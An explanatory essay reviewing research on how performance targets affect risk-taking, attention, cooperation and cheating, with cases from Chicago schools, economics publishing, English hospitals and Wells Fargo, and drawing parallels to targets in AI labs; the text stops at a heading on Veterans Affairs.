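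Participants had to reach a target total profit after ten simulated years. The moderate goal was $60 million, which half of the players in earlier trials had reached when doing their best. The stretch goal was $315 million, which one in ten had reached. The first experiment used 39 small teams of managers on an executive MBA course, who averaged more than ten years' work experience. The second used 59 university students, who worked alone and received small cash bonuses for meeting their targets. All played the ten years three times, and Gary and colleagues compared the results of the third attempt.

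The stretch goal did not reliably raise profits in either experiment. Among the managers, half of the stretch-goal teams made $6 million or less, while the typical moderate-goal team made well over $100 million. But a few stretch-goal teams did so well that their group averaged $144 million, slightly more than the moderate-goal group. The students' results followed a similar pattern, with average profits of $362 million under the stretch goal and $149 million under the moderate one. Even this gap was not statistically significant, because a few very large successes accounted for so much of it. With only 59 students, the experiment can't rule out a substantial average benefit.

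The stretch goal's clearest effect was to widen the spread of results. Among managers, the standard deviation of profits was about twice as large under the stretch goal, and among students it was more than four times as large. Whether this is good or bad depends on who bears the risk. An investor with shares in thirty companies may be happy with one enormous success and many failures, but the employees and customers of a single company may not be.

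Gary and colleagues also asked the students how committed they felt to their goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Between the first and third attempts, commitment fell from 5.4 to 4.0 among students with the stretch goal and rose from 5.8 to 6.1 among those with the moderate goal. Students with the stretch goal were also more willing to take risks by the third attempt. Locke and Latham's claim that performance keeps rising with difficulty depends on people staying committed, and a very difficult goal can reduce that commitment. The bonuses may have added to the effect, since students with the stretch goal had less chance of earning them.

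Other experiments link difficult goals to risk-taking more directly. Ordóñez and colleagues cite work by Larrick, Heath and Wu in which people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles than people with vague or easier ones. In a 2002 study by Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec, more negotiations ended without a deal when negotiators had stretch goals. Mussweiler and Strack found that people with a challenging goal on an intelligence test scored higher than people with an easy one, but had more doubts about their own intelligence afterward.

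Capability milestones and launch dates in AI labs often resemble stretch goals, since nobody can be sure they are achievable. The airline experiment suggests that the worst results of such targets deserve attention as well as the average. However, the worst result in the simulation was bankruptcy, and it did not include harm to other people, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether managers would risk safety as readily as they risked profit.

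### What people stop noticing

In a well-known 1999 experiment on narrow attention, which set no performance target, Simons and Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count the passes made by the players in white shirts. Partway through, a man in a black gorilla suit walked into the middle of the scene, beat his chest and walked off. Ordóñez and colleagues report that most of the people counting failed to notice him, and use the study to explain how a goal can blind people to other problems.

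The study is weak evidence about workplace targets. The viewers counted without a target to reach, and the task occupied their eyes continuously for a short time. An engineer with a launch date, by contrast, can pause, talk to a colleague and read a test report. The comparison fits better when an engineer is scanning a long record of test results for one kind of error.

In 1990, Staw and Boettger used a task closer to office work. They gave students a paragraph, supposedly from a brochure promoting their business college, with grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students whose goal was to correct the grammar or to correct the content. As in many real jobs, the task had a clear purpose, and anyone who thought about that purpose would have seen that a brochure with false statements shouldn't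 be printed.

Students with a grammar goal may have overlooked the content errors, or they may have seen them and assumed that someone else would deal with them. If people overlook problems, a manager can ask them to make a separate check, but if they see problems and keep quiet, they need to know that reporting them is part of the job. The experiment tested goals that named one part of a task, not goals that were hard to reach, so it supports the worry about what a target leaves out, whatever its level. A team whose only target is a programming benchmark has a narrow goal even if the target score is modest.

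Adding a second goal for the neglected work doesn't always solve the problem. In a 1992 experiment by Gilliland and Landis, people selecting stocks had one goal for how many they evaluated and another for the quality of their choices. When both goals were difficult, participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people favour whichever goal is easier to reach and measure. They also cite Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, who found that people with several goals tend to concentrate on one.

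Gilliland and Landis's task is the closest of the three to a target in an AI lab, because both demands were explicit and competed for the same time. A team that must test a product thoroughly and launch it by a set date faces a similar choice, and the date is much easier to check than the thoroughness. The stock-pickers sacrificed quality only when both goals were hard, which suggests that a lab could protect testing by making the deadline easier. This would delay the launch but would not require a better measure of thoroughness.

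### Helping colleagues

Goals can also change how people treat others who depend on them. In *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010) ran two experiments in which groups built towers. Groups had individual goals, a shared group goal, both, or a nonspecific goal. Those with only individual goals cooperated little and performed poorly. Those with a nonspecific goal cooperated and performed well, which van Mierlo and Kleingeld had not expected. They concluded that when a group has to be both fast and accurate, a difficult quantity goal may lead its members to take risks that stop them from reaching it.

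Kleingeld and colleagues reviewed other experiments on groups whose members depended on one another. They found that individual goals to maximise one's own performance lowered group performance by 1.75 standard deviations, which would put the average group below about 96% of comparison groups. Individual goals to maximise one's contribution to the group raised group performance by 1.20 standard deviations. The first estimate comes from six results and the second from only four, with a margin of about one standard deviation either way, so the sizes are very uncertain. The harm from self-centred goals is still one of the largest effects in this field of research.

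A leaderboard of AI use like the one at Meta encourages people to maximise their own numbers. The experiments suggest that this is most harmful when employees need one another's help to finish their work. A shared benchmark score would be less harmful in this respect, since one engineer's help to another raises the number for both. But participants in these experiments worked on a single joint task, whereas colleagues in a company often help with projects that aren't their own, expect the favour back months later, and work for managers who may notice who helps.

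### What short experiments leave out

The ten air-traffic trials lasted 100 minutes in total, and the phone-company simulation took about an hour and a half. Research projects in an AI lab can last for months, long enough for people to grow used to a target, become exhausted by it or find ways around it. Even within one session of the simulation, the market-share lead of students with the learning goal over those told to do their best grew from one percentage point in the second simulated year to 3.6 points in the thirteenth. These results don't show whether the lead would have kept growing or vanished once everyone had learned the game.

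Many of the participants were students whose careers did not depend on the results. Gary and colleagues found much the same pattern among experienced managers as among students, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why stretch goals failed to raise profits reliably. The low stakes are a bigger problem for the experiments on attention and helping. An employee might neglect unmeasured work more than a student would if a promotion were at risk, or less if they would later have to repair the damage.

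The simulations also contained working strategies by design, so participants who persisted had a good chance of eventually succeeding. A research team may spend months looking for a method that doesn't exist, and experiments on solvable problems can't show when a difficult target would make such a team persist for too long.

Participants in the simulations were also supposed to improve the score itself. The students' only goal in running the simulated phone company was to gain market share, so a student who gained more had succeeded by definition. A benchmark score, by contrast, is only a proxy for a model's usefulness. The meta-analyses are strong evidence that targets raise the numbers people aim at, but they don't show how much this improves what those numbers are meant to measure.

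Experiments inside companies could address several of these problems, but Kleingeld and colleagues noticed a striking lack of recent ones on group goals. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, Gary explains that such experiments are rare because a company would have to give similar business units different targets and keep to them, which most companies are reluctant to do.

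## Controlled experiments on cheating

In the simulations described above, a computer kept score, so participants could not lie about their results. To study cheating, researchers let people report their own results, then secretly compare the reports with what they did.

### False reports of a simple score

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 undergraduates to make words from sets of seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. One group was told to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, a 90th-percentile result in a pilot study, but earned nothing for reaching it. A third had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it. The first two groups received a flat $10. Students in the third received an envelope containing $14 and were told to keep what they had earned and return the rest.

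Afterwards the students had at least 25 minutes to check their words with a dictionary. On a separate answer sheet, they ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made nine or more valid words. The researchers left the room, the students gave no names, and the workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes. The students did not know that each of them had received a unique set of letters in an extra round. Schweitzer and colleagues used these letters to match each workbook to its answer sheet, so they could identify false claims without knowing who had made them.

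| Group | Students | Valid words per round | Students who overstated at least once | Rounds overstated, per student who overstated | Overstated after making eight words | Overstated after making seven or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.46 | 10.5% | 1.5 | 15% of rounds | 1.5% of rounds |
| Goal without pay | 44 | 5.83 | 22.7% | 1.4 | 34% of rounds | 1.7% of rounds |
| Goal with pay | 53 | 6.17 | 30.2% | 2.25 | 48% of rounds | 8% of rounds |

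The paid goal nearly tripled the share of students who overstated their results. The effect size (d) on the fraction of missed rounds that each student overstated was about 0.54 for the paid goal and about 0.35 for the unpaid goal. These effects are similar in size to those of goals on performance.

The evidence that the unpaid goal led more students to overstate is much weaker than the evidence for the paid goal. The unpaid goal more than doubled the share who overstated, but the rise of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The result counted as statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. In their 2002 report of the same experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues used a two-sided test and called the difference marginal. The gap between the paid and unpaid goals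 could also be due to chance.

The last two columns test the prediction that false reports are most common just short of a target. Part of the peak at eight words is probably honest error, because one doubtful word is enough to turn eight into nine, while a student with five would have to be wrong about four. Even students told to do their best overstated more often at eight. But honest error should affect all three groups equally, and students with a goal overstated more than twice as often at eight words as students without one. The final column, calculated from the published totals, shows that among students who missed by two words or more, those with the unpaid goal overstated about as rarely as those with no goal. The unpaid goal therefore increased overstatement only among students who missed by one word, as the idea of goals as reference points implies. The paid goal also led some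 students to invent several words.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that many of the false claims were calculated lies, noting that students with a goal rarely made the opposite mistake of denying a success. But some students may have been doing something between lying and making an honest mistake: they badly wanted a ninth word, so they gave themselves the benefit of the doubt when they checked a dubious one.

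The goals had a clearer effect on how many students cheated than on how much each cheater overstated. The number of rounds that cheaters overstated did not differ reliably between groups. About 70% of the students with the paid goal never overstated their results, although they had good reason to think nobody could catch them. Only one student took an extra dollar without first claiming to have earned it.

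Even when only a minority of people cheat, they can mislead a manager. Judging by the answer sheets, students reached nine words in 13.5% of rounds when doing their best and in 33.3% with the paid goal. The true rates were 12.0% and 24.3%, so false claims account for more than a third of the apparent improvement.

### Goals, money and rank

The 2004 experiment compared a paid target with no performance pay, so it can't show whether the target or the money caused the extra cheating. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (Cadsby, Song and Tapon, 2010) compared three kinds of performance pay among 158 Canadian students, who did a word task much like the earlier one. One group earned a piece rate of 40 cents a word. Another earned a bonus of $3.60 for every round in which they made at least nine words, and a third competed in a tournament that paid $3.60 for each round in which they ranked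 in roughly the top 15%.

Another participant marked each student's words, and the student could then change the marks before reporting a total. This let the researchers distinguish students who changed a correct mark in their own favour from those who left a marker's mistake uncorrected. The cheating figures below count only the first group.

| Pay | Students | Correct words in seven rounds | Students who over-claimed | Over-claimed words per student | Over-claimed words per student who over-claimed |
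|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 52 | 41.6 | 25% | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Bonus for reaching a target | 56 | 43.8 | 46% | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| Tournament | 50 | 42.4 | 26% | 1.4 | 5.3 |

More students cheated under the target bonus, and those who cheated did so more, while output was about the same under all three schemes. The incentives help explain this, since a student with eight words gained $3.60 from one false word under the target bonus, compared with 40 cents under the piece rate. Cadsby and colleagues again found that students cheated most when they were close to the target. Each additional word they were short cut the odds of a false claim by more than three quarters. Because a bonus was at stake, however, this can't show that people care about a goal for its own sake.

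The averages don't show that one student in the piece-rate group made 38 of its 79 over-claimed words, counting those that resulted from a marker's mistake. Someone who cheats to reach a target has little reason to claim more than it requires, whereas under a piece rate every further false claim earns more money. Cadsby and colleagues show that which scheme produces more cheating can't be predicted from economic theory alone, because it depends on how quickly a person's guilt grows with the size of the lie.

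One weakness of the design is that each pay scheme ran in a single session of 50 to 56 students, so anything peculiar to a session, such as students noticing that others were changing their marks, would look like an effect of the scheme. About a quarter of the words over-claimed in the target group earned no money, which suggests that some students sincerely believed the marker was wrong.

*Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised June 2026) separates the components of a goal system more directly. Targets alone led to minimal cheating, but cheating rose substantially when the researchers encouraged people to compare themselves with others or paid them more for each extra unit of performance. If this finding holds up, a private target for a research team should lead to less cheating than a public leaderboard with the same numbers. The finding seems to conflict with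 the low rate of cheating in Cadsby and colleagues' tournament, where students also competed with one another. The tournament may have discouraged cheating because a false claim took money from another participant and no student could know how many false words would be enough to win.

How an organisation describes a reward may also matter. In *Unintended consequences of performance incentives*, Nagel, Patel and colleagues (2020) paid undergraduates to solve mathematical problems, varying the pay structure and whether the pay was presented as a gain or a loss. When a piece rate was presented as a loss, students performed better but also cheated more. The experiment can't show whether harder goals strengthen this effect, because students found both the easier and the harder goal very difficult.

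This finding suggests that some of the extra cheating by students with the paid goal in the 2004 experiment may have come from reluctance to part with money. They began with $14 and had to give back what they had not earned. An ordinary bonus, paid after the result, might tempt people less.

### One hard goal after another

AI labs set new targets soon after the old ones expire, so the effect of repeated goals matters as much as that of a single goal. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) compared five patterns over several rounds: high goals, low goals, rising goals, falling goals and an instruction to do one's best. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, the participants were 159 undergraduates who worked for money. More of them cheated under high goals, and the effect grew with the number of consecutive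 goals. Starting with a very hard goal also increased cheating, even if later goals were easier.

Welsh and Ordóñez explained the link between goals and unethical behavior with ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?*, goals first raised people's effort and then wore them down, until they were more likely to behave unethically.

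Two large preregistered replications of ego depletion found average effects close to zero. Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated one in 23 laboratories, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) coordinated the other in 36. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their predictions and methods before they collect the data, which prevents them from choosing the most favorable analysis later.

These failures cast more doubt on the depletion explanation than on any observed difference in cheating. Welsh and Ordóñez assigned goals at random, so a difference between the groups would still need a cause even if self-control does not run down with use. But they did not assign depletion at random, so a statistical link between depletion and cheating can't show that one caused the other. People might cheat more in later rounds because they have learned that nobody checks, because high goals produce more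 failures to cover up, or because they have come to resent the goals. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Rest between deadlines would help if tiredness were the cause, but not if staff had learned that false reports go unnoticed.

The link between goals and cheating is also uncertain. In Keith's *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* (2018), 101 people did a search task in five rounds with high goals, rising goals or an instruction to do their best. The experiment repeated and extended an American one, and its design resembles Welsh and Ordóñez's. Keith did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour, but people with rising goals considered them less fair and felt less committed to them, especially in the later rounds.

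With about 34 people in each goal condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If high goals raised the share of people who cheated from 10% to 30%, roughly as the paid goal did in 2004, it would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. Welsh, one of the original researchers, predicted in a 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Extending the Self-Regulatory Model Linking High Goals and Unethical Behavior*, that even a single high goal would deplete people and lead them to cheat, including on unrelated matters. The results generally did not support this either.

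### How people justify it

Another explanation is moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that an ordinary moral rule doesn't apply to what they are doing. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020) developed this explanation in *Motivated to disengage*, using three studies in workplaces and the laboratory. In their account, high goals change how people reason about questionable acts, as well as making success more attractive. The effect depends on how committed people are to the goal. In the 2004 experiment, by contrast, students who overstated their results were no more committed to the goal than those who didn't.

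Niven and Healy (2015), in *Susceptibility to the 'dark side' of goal-setting*, tested whether some people are more prone than others to behave unethically when given a goal. They randomly gave working people either a specific goal or a vague one, then had them respond to an ethical dilemma and do a word task. In the dilemma, people with the specific goal were more likely to recommend unethical methods. In the word task, the specific goal made people more likely to overstate their performance only if they had a strong general tendency to justify questionable behaviour. A lab with a few such people in charge of its measurements could therefore have a problem that a test of its average employee would miss.

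The near-miss effect may also depend on whether people's progress slows as they near the goal. In two experiments for the thesis *Goal-setting and unethical behavior*, Nishioka found some support for the idea that a narrow miss leads to more lying when progress has been steady or accelerating, but has little effect when progress has been slowing.

### The replication record

The best-documented recent replication attempt in this field concerns a different kind of goal, appearing competent to others. In 2019, Daumiller and Janke reported an experiment with 169 university students. Those encouraged to appear competent cheated more, but only when they expected the researchers to judge their answers rather than how they reached them.

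In *The effect of performance goals and evaluation standard on cheating*, Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026) ran two further preregistered experiments, with 238 students in a laboratory and 253 online. They encouraged half the students to make a very good impression and offered them up to €5 for good performance. The students took a supposed aptitude test that included impossible anagrams and very hard factual questions.

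In the laboratory, students judged by results had 1.78 times the odds of claiming to have solved an impossible anagram. Online, judging by results had no effect on these claims (odds ratio 0.99). However, online students who were encouraged to impress or judged by results were more likely to answer the hard questions correctly, probably by looking up the answers (odds 1.76 and 2.13 times as high, respectively). Neither effect appeared in the laboratory. Fritz and colleagues concluded that the effects were inconsistent, and they did not clearly reproduce the combination that Daumiller and Janke had found.

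Since their students had no numerical level to reach, these experiments don't contradict the 2004 result. They show how easily an effect on cheating can change with the task and the setting. They also suggest that surveys can undercount cheating. In the laboratory, 38.4% of students claimed to have solved at least one impossible anagram, but only 7.2% admitted to cheating. Some may have believed they had found a word, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

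None of the experiments on goals and cheating described here appears to have been retracted. The article by Nagel and colleagues has a correction notice, but it covers only minor changes that do not affect the academic content. No one appears to have published a large preregistered replication of the 2004 experiment, despite its influence. Two separate teams have found evidence that a target with money attached increases false reports. The evidence that a target does so by itself is much weaker, since the effect was marginal in 2004, minimal in Chao and Larkin's experiment, and limited to certain people in Niven and Healy's.

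### What reduced cheating

The most promising remedy is to replace outcome goals with learning goals. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* that outcome goals make people focus on avoiding failure, which leads them to cheat. In their laboratory and workplace studies, learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, even when the goals were difficult.

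These learning goals differ from the one in the phone-company simulation, which asked students to find six strategies. In Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, one of the researchers explains that some participants had the same performance goal as others but heard a different reason for it. Cheating fell substantially when the researchers said they cared more about participants' learning and development than about the final result. An organisation might therefore be able to reduce cheating by changing how it explains a target, without changing the target itself.

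This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The studies come from one team, and the workplace studies examined goals that employees already had, so those with learning goals may have differed from the others in other ways. The studies also found no loss of performance, but this does not prove that there was none. The greatest practical difficulty is convincing employees that learning matters most. A student has no reason to doubt a researcher who says so, but an engineer who has seen colleagues promoted for hitting launch dates may well doubt a manager who does.

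In an experiment by Cadsby and colleagues, replacing a target bonus with a piece rate also reduced cheating without lowering output, but the experiment ran only one session per scheme. A piece rate would be hard to apply to benchmark scores or launches, which don't come in equal units that a lab could pay for one by one.

Moral reminders have a worse record. In a much-cited 2008 experiment, people who first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved, on average, 1.45 fewer problems than people who recalled ten books they had read. When 25 research teams repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants in total, the reminder did not reliably reduce cheating.

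### From students to professionals

An engineer who invents a benchmark score risks a career, while an anonymous student who invents a word for $2 risks only a guilty conscience. The engineer also leaves behind code and records that a colleague can check, and Schweitzer and colleagues accept that goals may not significantly increase unethical behaviour where people can see one another's output. But the engineer may also have far more than $2 to gain, so higher stakes could make cheating more or less likely.

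There is some evidence that petty cheating in a laboratory reflects conduct elsewhere. Fritz and colleagues cite research by Cohn and Maréchal that linked it to misconduct at school. Cadsby and colleagues describe a field experiment at a telephone fundraising company, in which some employees cheated more when monitoring fell and others did not. This resembles the laboratory results, in which only a minority of people respond to the opportunity to cheat.

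The experiments may be a better guide to judgement calls than to outright fabrication, even though they counted only claims that a dictionary could prove false. A researcher testing an AI model can do many things that no colleague would call lying, such as reporting the best of several runs or excluding a question that seems badly worded. Schweitzer and colleagues expected near misses to produce more cheating partly because small misstatements are easier to justify, and these choices are easier still. Making the work visible protects against such choices only if a colleague repeats the test and knows how many attempts came before.

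Cadsby and colleagues point out that auditing unusually high reports would catch people who exaggerate under a piece rate but miss those who cheat to reach a target, because they have no reason to report much more than the target. They suggest randomly checking people who claim to have reached the target. The peak at eight words suggests that a lab with time for only a few checks should start with results that barely passed.

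## Records and inquiries from other organisations

Students in the cheating experiments had only a few dollars at stake, but a teacher, an economist or a hospital manager can gain or lose a career over a measured result. Their work also leaves records that outsiders can search for signs of distortion. Because nobody assigned their targets at random, researchers need another way to estimate what the records would have looked like without pressure to meet a target.

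### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a yearly multiple-choice exam, mainly to show parents and teachers how children were progressing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that didn't improve could lose its whole staff, though no elementary school did during the period. Pupils in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up.

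Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched the test answers of pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000 for evidence that teachers or administrators had altered answer sheets. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped and then rose little or fell the next year, since pupils can't build on knowledge they never had. They also looked for odd patterns, such as identical blocks of answers across a class, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

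An honest class can show both signs by chance. Suppose that 5% of honest classes have an unusual jump in scores, 5% have odd answers, and the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 classes, about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 should then show both signs by chance. If 42 do, someone probably cheated in about 40 of them. Jacob and Levitt also allowed for some relationship between the signs, which they estimated from classes with unremarkable answers. They found about 200 more classrooms a year with both signs than they would expect by chance, or 4–5% of the total.

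This figure is probably too low. When the economists tested the method by changing three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the changes only 4% of the time. It also can't detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time. However, it rarely flags good teachers. In simulations where a teacher honestly raised scores by six questions for half the class, it flagged the teacher 2% of the time.

The city provided a stronger check in 2002. A few weeks after the exam, the economists retested 117 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. They had already suspected cheating in 76 of them, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*.

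| Classrooms | Reading: gain on the original test | Reading: change on the retest | Maths: gain on the original test | Maths: change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains and odd answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |

Randomly chosen classrooms lost 2.3 points on the retest, which gives an idea of how far scores fall without cheating. The suspected classrooms lost four to seven times as much. Classrooms with large gains but normal answers kept nearly all of their gains, so a large gain on its own was a poor reason for suspicion.

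Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in average or better classrooms, where the new rules posed little threat to teachers. Teachers most often altered the answers of pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the norm on which probation depended. This resembles the near-miss cheating in the laboratory, although here too people had something to gain besides the satisfaction of reaching a goal. Teachers who supervised their own class's exam were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. This is relevant to AI labs, which run most of their own tests.

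The cheating distorted the citywide results only slightly. The Chicago Reporter cited an earlier estimate by the same economists that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the rise in scores between 1993 and 1999. The rest of the rise may not all reflect better education, since teachers can also raise scores by drilling pupils on the kinds of questions in the test.

### Sales at the end of the year

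A salesperson can raise this year's total without inventing sales by persuading a customer to buy in December instead of January. Steenburgh describes how the economist Paul Oyer looked for this in company accounts. Across many industries, revenue tended to rise in the last quarter of a company's fiscal year and dip in the first quarter of the next. Because companies end their fiscal years in different months, Oyer could separate this pattern from ordinary seasonal changes such as Christmas shopping.

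Salespeople may also work harder as a deadline approaches and then rest, which would leave much the same pattern. Moving a sale forward by a month adds nothing to the company's total sales over two years, while extra effort does. Steenburgh studied individual salespeople's orders and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder. The pattern Oyer found is therefore good evidence that targets affect timing or effort, but weak evidence of gaming.

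### Researchers facing a numerical line

The closest parallel to AI researchers with a numerical target comes from academic economics. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This corresponds to an estimate whose size is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a ratio called the z-statistic. The threshold is a convention, so the z-statistics of honestly reported results should be spread smoothly across it. But economists' careers depend on publishing, and many believe that journals prefer significant results.

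In *Star Wars* (2016), Brodeur, Lé and colleagues collected 50,000 tests from three leading journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The displaced results made up 10–20% of those that narrowly passed. IZA's *Star Wars* (2013), a summary of an earlier version, attributes this pattern to researchers turning nearly significant results into significant ones while leaving clearly insignificant ones alone, as the theory of near misses predicts.

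Such changes, which researchers call p-hacking, include adding data until a result becomes significant, dropping inconvenient observations and trying different statistical controls. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes examined 21,740 tests from 25 journals in *Methods Matter* (2020) and found that the opportunity for p-hacking depends on the method. A randomised trial's design settles many choices in advance, while researchers using instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes from non-randomised data, have many more decisions to make. About 16% of the expected insignificant results were missing from instrumental-variable studies, compared with 1.5% for randomised trials. The problem had not lessened over time.

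Some of the cluster comes from rounding. If a paper gives an estimate of 0.020 and a standard error of 0.010, the ratio is 2, just over the significance threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be between about 1.86 and 2.16. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) reports that correcting for this can remove much of the apparent evidence of p-hacking in economics journals. The difference between methods has held up better. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022), in a reply also called *Methods Matter*, report that two critics, Kranz and Pütz, replicated the 2020 results after applying their own correction for rounding.

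Journals could also create a cluster at the significance thresholds by rejecting papers with insignificant results, even if no economist adjusted an analysis. To separate the two causes, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, obtained manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, including rejected ones. The 20,206 tests in 705 manuscripts were already clustered at the thresholds on submission. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without review, while reviewers tended to favour significant results, so peer review as a whole had little effect on the distribution. Some authors may already have revised their papers for another journal, but authors' decisions before submitting probably explain much of the cluster.

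The same team surveyed economists anonymously about those decisions. About half had at least once reported only some of their outcomes or analyses. Some 26% had changed a hypothesis to match the results, and 18% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing how this affected the results. About 30% had abandoned a study or held back a paper in the past five years after finding no effect. Few of them would have thought they were committing fraud, and some of the choices can be reasonable.

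Sharing data and code seems to help little. IZA's summary reports that it was not linked to a substantially smaller cluster, perhaps because shared files leave out the analyses an author discarded. Writing a detailed plan beforehand works better. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found significantly less p-hacking in registered trials that had a complete analysis plan. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be to fix the number of runs, the scoring rules and the reasons for excluding a question before testing a model.

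*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), by contrast, reports at most weak evidence of clustering around the threshold for statistical significance. Some of the studies had millions of observations, so even small effects were significant without p-hacking. But the narrowest comparison around the threshold included only three results, too few to rule out p-hacking.

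### Hospital waiting times in England

English hospitals had targets for planned treatment and emergency care, and managers could lose their jobs for missing them, a regime critics called "targets and terror". The government cut the longest permitted wait for planned treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health-economics research organisation.

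*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the regime. The share of waiting patients who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months fell in England relative to Scotland. Both published and unpublished figures showed this improvement, though its size differed between them.

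The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits fell along with the longest ones. Hospitals therefore did not meet the targets just by treating the longest-waiting patients first and making everyone else wait longer. Later work with data on individual English hospitals found no apparent decline in other aspects of care. This is evidence against neglect, but only for the kinds of care that hospitals recorded.

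Some hospitals falsified their waiting lists. In December 2001 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In three of the trusts this had gone on for about three years or more, so it began under earlier, milder targets. Because hospitals altered their records, a fall in recorded waits is not enough to prove that patients benefited.

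Evidence about patients comes mainly from emergency departments. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and later 95%, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. The target caused many patients' waits to end just before the four-hour mark. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) used this cluster to measure the target's effects. They used the parts of the distribution of waits that the target should not have affected to estimate how long patients would have waited without it, then compared the estimate with actual waits.

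The target shortened the waits it affected by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. A critic might call the extra admissions gaming, since admitting a patient ends the recorded wait. But deaths in the month after the visit fell by 14% among affected patients, and hospitals would find it much harder to hide a death than to alter a recorded time.

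Over a full year the relative benefit was smaller. The chance of dying fell from 9% to 8.7%, a relative fall of about 3%, according to IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*. With roughly five million affected patients, this meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Each year of healthy life gained cost between £20,000 and £30,000, in line with what the health service normally accepts for a treatment.

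Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved these lives. In a comparison the researchers published on VoxEU, mortality fell further in groups of patients whose waits had fallen further, but not in groups with more extra admissions. This suggests that the shorter waits mattered more, though the researchers caution that these links don't establish a cause. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on a separate study of more than five million patients in England, which linked delays of six to eight hours in admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed. Patients who were hard to treat may have waited longer, so some of those deaths might have happened anyway.

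One likely reason the target succeeded is that waiting itself harmed patients, so even a manager who cared only about keeping the job would have helped them by shortening their waits. A benchmark score is different because nobody benefits directly from a model's answers to test questions.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted to sell eight products to each household that banked with it, under the slogan "Eight is great". Branch employees had sales goals, and managers compared their results often. In April 2017 the bank's independent directors published an investigation, which reported that some managers called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the bank's regions to meet them. The investigators found that managers pressed employees to sell products that customers didn't want, and that employees who fell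 short feared for their jobs.

Some Wells Fargo employees opened accounts and ordered credit cards without customers' permission. Others moved customers' money into new accounts to make them look active. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. Its own analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised. In 2017 a wider review raised the combined total to about 3.5 million. Both counts relied heavily on how customers used their accounts, so they probably include some genuine accounts and miss some false ones.

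The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years, or about 1% of its branch staff each year. Its leaders long took this small share as a sign that individuals were at fault. The directors' investigation concluded instead that the bank's sales culture and performance management were the root cause. As goals became harder, dismissals for misconduct rose and customers put money into a smaller share of new accounts. Both trends reversed after the bank began lowering its goals. The bank was also improving its supervision by then, so the lower goals may not fully explain the reversal. Even so, trends that followed the goals in both directions are better evidence than an executive's admission after a scandal.

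### Waiting lists at Veterans Affairs

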